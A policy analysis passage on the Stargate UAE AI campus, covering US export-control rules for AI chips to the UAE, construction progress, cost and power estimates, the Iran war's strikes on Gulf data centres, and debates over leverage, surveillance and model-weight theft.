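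American export law sorts countries into groups, which determine the exceptions an exporter can use. The UAE had been in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which carry extra restrictions because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. BIS removed it from both and added it to A:5, a group of close partners that includes South Korea and many European states. This alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips in practice, because BIS was not enforcing the requirement against A:5 countries. BIS therefore added a provision that keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts only approved entities.

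| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence for AI chips? | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No date set |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
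| State-owned corporations, government contractors and other companies | Yes, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) and every end user are approved. If even one end user is unapproved, the whole shipment requires a licence.

The approval extends to American companies' subsidiaries, but for G42 it names only the holding company, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. It does not name Khazna, which builds the data centres. This shouldn't matter if Khazna only provides the building, power and cooling, but Khazna would need its own approval to receive the chips.

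MGX is unusual in that BIS helps it through licensing policy without putting it on the list. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* treats this as a sign that BIS may help other Emirati companies the same way. BIS benefits because it still sees each of MGX's orders before the chips leave, which it no longer does for G42's.

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licence applications, have no named role. This makes approval faster, but it removes two agencies that could object and leaves the decision with three officials whom the president can dismiss at will.

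BIS expected the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips, so that figure doesn't show how many chips the rule frees. The rule doesn't make G42's monitoring a condition of its licence-free purchases. BIS may have private commitments from the company, but its public leverage over G42 is now mainly the threat of letting the approval lapse.

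### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 automatically lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a notice first. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply through the same process as any other company. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the date as 10 April, but the published rule gives 6 April in both the explanation and the legal text.

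BIS doesn't define "U.S. company" in the rule, but it calls the eight approved American companies "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that the location of the head office counts. On that reading, G42, which builds the campus, could qualify by moving its headquarters to the United States, and Sheikh Tahnoun could stay in control. If BIS looks at ownership instead, he would have to give up his majority.

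G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, TNW wrote, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and its representative declined to comment on potential transactions. The reports don't identify a buyer.

TNW argues that American ownership would be the only arrangement G42 didn't have to renew, and that no one can finance several gigawatts of data centres on access that may end. The first claim is too strong, because BIS can amend the list at any time, including the entries for American companies. The second is sound for G42's own purchases, but the campus could grow without G42 owning the chips, since eight American companies can already send theirs without a deadline. The deadline most threatens G42's plan to own computing power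 itself and do more than build for American tenants.

Suppose an exporter sends 100 Nvidia racks, with 7,200 Blackwell chips, to Stargate UAE for OpenAI to use. Before 10 July 2026, the exporter needed a licence whether G42 or Oracle received the racks. Since then, whether it needs one has depended on the recipient, the users and the date. The table assumes that BIS takes no further action on G42.

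| Recipient | End users | Up to the April 2027 deadline | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | OpenAI | No licence | Licence required |
| Oracle | OpenAI | No licence | No licence |
| Oracle | OpenAI and G42 | No licence | Licence required |
| Oracle | OpenAI and MGX | Licence required | Licence required |

Epoch AI lists G42 as the cluster's likely owner and expects the full gigawatt in early 2028, so many of the racks would arrive after the deadline. The partners could avoid the problem by making Oracle the recipient, as long as G42 didn't use the machines. Customers who only send questions to OpenAI's models, such as an Emirati bank, probably wouldn't need to be on the approved list, because export law defines an end user as whoever receives and uses the equipment itself.

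### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Until November 2026, renting out compute was largely outside US export law. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia racks in a third country even if it could not buy them.

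The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

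The rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million points on BIS's performance scale. That equals about 760 H100s, or 300 Blackwells in just over four racks. Stargate UAE's first stage would hold more than 300 times as many Blackwells.

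An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because BIS adds up the compute across data centres that work as one. The rule also applies if the use of the chips changes after delivery. For example, G42 would need a licence if it received chips for OpenAI and later rented them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

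The remote-use control applies to the campus even though the UAE is not one of the five countries on which BIS imposed new chip licence requirements (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). BIS placed the control in part 744 of its regulations, and under the July rule, approved status doesn't override part 744. G42, Oracle and the Emirati government are therefore all subject to the control. It also gives legal force to the customer checks that the two governments promised in May 2025, since data centres now have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

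The effect on the UAE's ordinary licence requirement is harder to determine. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the requirement for the most powerful chips by continuing to apply a worldwide rule to the UAE. In November it rescinded that rule, a remnant of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the new country controls as additions to the existing ones, so BIS probably meant to keep the UAE's. But if it left the UAE out of the amended text, unapproved Emirati companies could buy those chips without a licence, and the April deadline would have much less effect.

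BIS also warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE could then lose the status it gained in July.

### Smuggling and remote use

Critics have worried since the deal was first reported that the chips, or their computing power, would end up in China. The conditions protect better against theft from the campus than against customers who hide their identity.

Racks would be difficult to remove from the working site without OpenAI and Oracle noticing, even before G42 adds location checks. Each 72-chip rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and the two companies are to operate the cluster. Smugglers would find it easier to use a false buyer or divert a shipment in transit. BIS acknowledges in the July rule that illicit networks could exploit the UAE's favourable status and busy transport links, and it keeps an export control officer in the country.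 One officer is a weak safeguard for a major trading hub, but this risk lies mostly outside the campus.

Checks on remote use depend on knowing who is behind a customer. A Chinese company could rent through a front company with a hidden owner, or split its rentals among unconnected providers to stay below the threshold at each. TNW reported that US officials had already worried about Chinese firms buying Blackwell-class servers through overseas subsidiaries. The November rule blocks the simplest version of this for rented compute because it applies to the customer's ultimate parent. It doesn't help if the parent is secret and the provider has no reason to suspect it.

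Helberg, answering for the administration at the February hearing, said the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China whenever Washington raised them, and that similar concerns arose with most US partners, including Canada. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, has dismissed the idea that Gulf chip exports open a route to China. But Helberg's evidence is about how the UAE responds once the US finds a problem. It doesn't show that American officials would find one, so it matters whether they get direct access to G42's records.

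Supporters also have an argument that doesn't depend on perfect monitoring. According to CSIS, some experts in Washington think American chips could draw undecided countries away from Chinese technology. The Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would accept conditions to get the chips, and G42's removal of Huawei equipment supports that assumption. Refusing to export any chips would have prevented diversion from the campus, but it would also have left the US government with no conditions to enforce there.

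The case for the conditions is weakest when the Emirati state is the buyer. Under the July rule, any ministry and the armed forces can import the same chips without a licence or an expiry date, while G42's planned monitoring covers only G42's own infrastructure. A government agency running its own cluster would still have to obey the November rule, but it would not have publicly promised to let American officials see what happens inside.

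## Construction, the Iran war and the debate over computing power in the Gulf

G42 cannot use the chips it is now allowed to buy until it has buildings with the power and cooling to run them. As of early December 2026, no partner appears to have announced that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were running.

### Construction so far

Workers began clearing the site on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after the companies announced the project. The latest satellite image in Epoch AI's tracking of the site, from 16 November 2025, shows two partly finished buildings of 100 megawatts each and no clear sign of work on others.

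In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala and a G42 board member, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the end of the year as the new date. The third quarter passed without an announced opening, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still said the opening was expected in 2026.

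Epoch AI projects that both buildings will be operating in December 2026, based on the November 2025 image and a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The image predates the war, so it can't show how much the fighting slowed the work. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites satellite images that suggest construction was still progressing in July. In September, people familiar with the project told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) that work had continued after the builders took steps to protect their staff at the height of the war.

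Finished buildings could still be partly empty for lack of chips. Only a "first batch" had reached G42 before the July export rule, according to Just Security.

The full gigawatt requires eight more buildings. In its most optimistic case, Epoch AI assumed that work on all eight would start in December 2025 and take a year and a half, like the first two. It considers a staggered start more realistic and on that basis estimates that the full gigawatt will be ready in January 2028. If work on the eight buildings had not started by December 2026, the same pace would put the full gigawatt in mid-2028 at the earliest.

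### Compute, cost and electricity

Epoch AI estimates compute and cost at 200 megawatts and at 1 gigawatt. The middle column below is the difference between the two.

| | First 200 MW | Next 800 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 1,768,000 | 2,021,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,265 | 2,210 | 2,021 |
| Capital cost | $7.6 billion | $30.3 billion | $37.9 billion |
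| Cost per H100-equivalent | $30,000 | $17,000 | $19,000 |

Power grows fivefold between the two stages, but compute grows eightfold because newer chips do more calculations per watt. At the first stage's rate of 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the whole gigawatt would hold only about 1.3 million. Cost rises in line with power, at about $38 million per megawatt, so each unit of compute gets cheaper.

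Reuters puts the cost of the gigawatt at $30 billion, about a fifth less than Epoch AI does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites Bank of America research that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a modern data centre. Eighty per cent of Epoch AI's figure is $30.3 billion, so Reuters' number might cover the equipment but not the buildings. This is a guess, and the two figures may instead rest on different chip prices.

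The UAE's electricity demand is about 173 terawatt-hours a year, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Chambers and Partners' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). That is an average load of roughly 20 gigawatts. A 5-gigawatt campus running continuously would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, or a quarter of the total. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same share. Stargate UAE alone would use about 5%. If the 5 gigawatts cover only the computers, cooling would push the campus's share higher.

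Forecasters don't seem to expect anything close to this by 2030. Wood Mackenzie expects electricity use by all the UAE's data centres to rise from 3 terawatt-hours in 2025 to just over 6 in 2030, while Stargate UAE alone would use 8.8 a year at full load. Emirates NBD, a Dubai bank, expects the country's data-centre capacity to grow from 358 megawatts to about 950 by 2028, according to EnterpriseAM. Neither forecast is high enough to cover the existing data centres plus a full gigawatt at Stargate UAE. Chambers and Partners warns that faster growth may require more gas turbines. These are hard to get, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

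### The war reaches the data centres

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a "prolonged" recovery.

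Joseph Farsakh writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that the strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services across the region, and that Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. On 24 March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of a second disruption in Bahrain that month.

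Iran then threatened Stargate UAE by name. On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video with satellite images of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". The Next Web (2026) reported that Iran would strike if the United States carried out its threat to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, the threat covered energy and communications infrastructure in Israel and "all similar companies in the region that have American shareholders".

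A ceasefire followed within days, but Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) warned that Iran's targets remained active during the ceasefire. The ceasefire had collapsed by July, and Iranian missiles again hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain, Just Security reported. No outlet appears to have reported a strike on Stargate UAE.

In a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, six people familiar with the matter said the UAE was revising the plan for the campus. Four of the six said the single site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some of the centres underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes electronic jamming and interceptors against drones and missiles, and is also likely to include blast-resistant concrete and backup power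 and cooling.

The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. Two people told Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted. The first phase is the closest to completion, but it may also be the part of the project most exposed to attack.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". Both can be true if the first phase continues while officials revise the plans for the rest. Reuters couldn't establish how close a decision was or what the changes would cost, and the UAE doesn't appear to have published a new plan since.

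Spreading the chips across several sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but each new site would need its own power connection and defences. It would also make training harder, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, which is easiest within one site. Separate sites can still run finished models for users.

### Speed and money

The best argument for building in the UAE was speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years. They estimate that before the war, a typical project in the UAE took 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A year's delay costs an American data centre of this size about $550 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first,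 while an American developer must deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments. Karen Young, an energy scholar at Columbia University, similarly credits the UAE's "concentration of funding and decision-making" in MEED's *Gulf seizes AI opportunities*.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that total costs are similar in the UAE and the United States, and that energy is cheaper in the United States. Its model leaves out the time needed to connect large data centres to the grid, which is where the Carnegie model finds the UAE's advantage. Together, the two studies suggest that building in the UAE was about two months faster but not much cheaper.

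A war can easily wipe out a lead of two months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios, which they describe as highly uncertain.

| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in non-computer construction costs | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value of a UAE data centre compared with a US one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
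| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The known delay to Stargate UAE's first stage is closer to the short-war scenario. But fighting resumed in July, and the study's insurance assumptions may be too low. One estimate it cites put the price of war cover in the Gulf at 5% of the insured amount after the war began, or $5 million for $100 million of insurance. The UAE also relies on foreign engineers, who can leave. Only about 15% of its AI specialists were educated in the country, according to a workforce report cited in a Just Security article whose writers include two people who worked on the Carnegie model.

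Supporters also point to Gulf money. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that no other class of investor is paying $30–50 billion for a single gigawatt, and that state funds that plan over decades won't withdraw after a few strikes. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which built its chip industry under threat of invasion.

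The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is nearly 18 times Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, so the claim that no one else is paying such sums is wrong. Soliman is right about the Gulf's patience, though, as Al-Eqtisadiah found both the UAE and Saudi Arabia pressing ahead in September. Gulf money also moves risk away from American companies. If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI thinks likely, and a strike destroyed them, OpenAI would lose the service they provide but G42 would bear the loss of the hardware.

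### Nearby customers and American technology

Like the Commerce Department in 2025, Soliman argues that the Gulf is well placed to serve customers in South Asia and Africa. He expects this to matter more as companies shift from training models to running them for billions of people. But Farsakh notes that the undersea cables linking Gulf data centres to Africa and Asia pass through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, and that the war has threatened both. In 2024, damage to four Red Sea cables disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

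The political case is that the region will buy AI technology from someone, and Washington should want the seller to be American. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the May 2025 agreement as extending "the world's leading American tech stack" to a strategic partner, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE*. Just before the war, Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin argued in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* that China is a viable alternative supplier for the Gulf because its chips, though less advanced, come with fewer restrictions. American companies could also use the Gulf to reach African and Asian markets where China has had the advantage.

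Critics answer that Washington gave up more than it got. Just Security argues that the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return for the July export rule. It also notes that MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral, which suggests that Abu Dhabi wants options beyond American and Chinese technology. American technology has not pushed Chinese companies out of the UAE either. EnterpriseAM reported that Alibaba's cloud business has opened a second data centre in Dubai.

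The UAE has so far stayed loyal to American suppliers through the war. In May its ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, told a conference that his country was "all in on American tech", according to Soliman. But the war also showed the risk of that choice when Iran listed 29 technology targets across the region, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle sites, and called them legitimate military infrastructure. Farsakh reports that advisers to Gulf governments now ask whether siding with Washington protected those governments or made them a target. He expects the governments to seek more independence in foreign policy without moving their technology investment elsewhere.

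### Leverage, surveillance and stolen models

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reported that, after the May 2025 agreement, an unnamed US official said the most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE instead of the United States. Critics saw this as handing a strategic asset to an unelected government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the possible result to the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Even a host country with a single-digit share of the world's compute could cause real damage if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. They don't oppose all Gulf projects but argue that the United States should not "rely solely on Gulf autocracies".

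Yacoubian and Zabin doubt that compute can give a country the kind of power that oil did, because no country controls every part of the supply. The UAE has the electricity and land, but it needs American chips and software. Data-centre owners also replace their chips every three to six years, so a government that seized a site would soon own outdated machines.

That reply works better against seizure than against a shutdown. The UAE wouldn't need Nvidia's help to cut the power, though it would lose revenue and probably its future chip supply. Iran has shown that a country can also take compute offline without hosting it. The amount at stake depends on how much G42 builds. Stargate UAE is estimated to cost $37.9 billion over several years, compared with almost $1 trillion in worldwide data-centre spending in 2026 alone. The full campus would give Abu Dhabi much more leverage than the first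 gigawatt. The official's prediction about 2029 also becomes less likely if the UAE spreads the other 4 gigawatts over several sites.

The UAE could also use AI against its own people. Yacoubian and Zabin describe two police systems, Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon in Dubai, that use facial recognition to analyse images from thousands of cameras. They warn that such tools could further restrict political debate in states that punish dissent severely. The UAE built these systems without the campus, and facial recognition needs little compute compared with what a gigawatt site provides. The campus would matter more if the authorities wanted language models to read and summarise private messages on a national scale. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained publicly how it would prevent such use in the UAE. The events of 2026 did little to settle this argument.

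Another concern is theft of AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Just Security argues that the July rule makes weights harder to protect in the Gulf because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there. Supporters can point to the American companies that will operate Stargate UAE and to its network security. But the CSIS scholars who toured a G42 site doubted that normal commercial security would stop a determined state.

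The campus lets OpenAI serve nearby customers from Abu Dhabi, but this creates a risk of theft because OpenAI has to keep working copies of its models there. If the UAE spreads the campus over several sites, OpenAI may have to guard copies in more places. OpenAI could limit the risk by keeping its most advanced unreleased models in the United States, but it would then give up much of the site's value for training.

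### Can the Gulf defend its data centres?

Marks writes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that, before the war, Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, and Chris Chivvis warned in the Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical data centres. Yacoubian and Zabin named data centres, their power supply and undersea cables as likely targets.

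Soliman answers that the defences mostly worked. Up to 6 May, 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran launched got through. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". He also recommends spreading out the sites, strengthening the buildings and giving data centres the same military protection as energy facilities. In a later article, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) rejects the claim that no one knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

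An interception rate of 93% is less reassuring for a single valuable site. If Iran aimed 20 missiles at the campus and each had a 7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be about 76%. Dedicated air defences could lower that risk, but a larger attack would raise it. Even a few hits can have lasting effects. Amazon's regional services were still disrupted in September, six months after the first strikes.

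The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) proposes that Gulf countries back up one another's AI infrastructure in an emergency. This would help after an accident or an attack on one country, but less in a war like this one, in which Iran damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain within days of each other. Backup outside the region would be safer but farther from customers, and Soliman counts short distances among the Gulf's main advantages.
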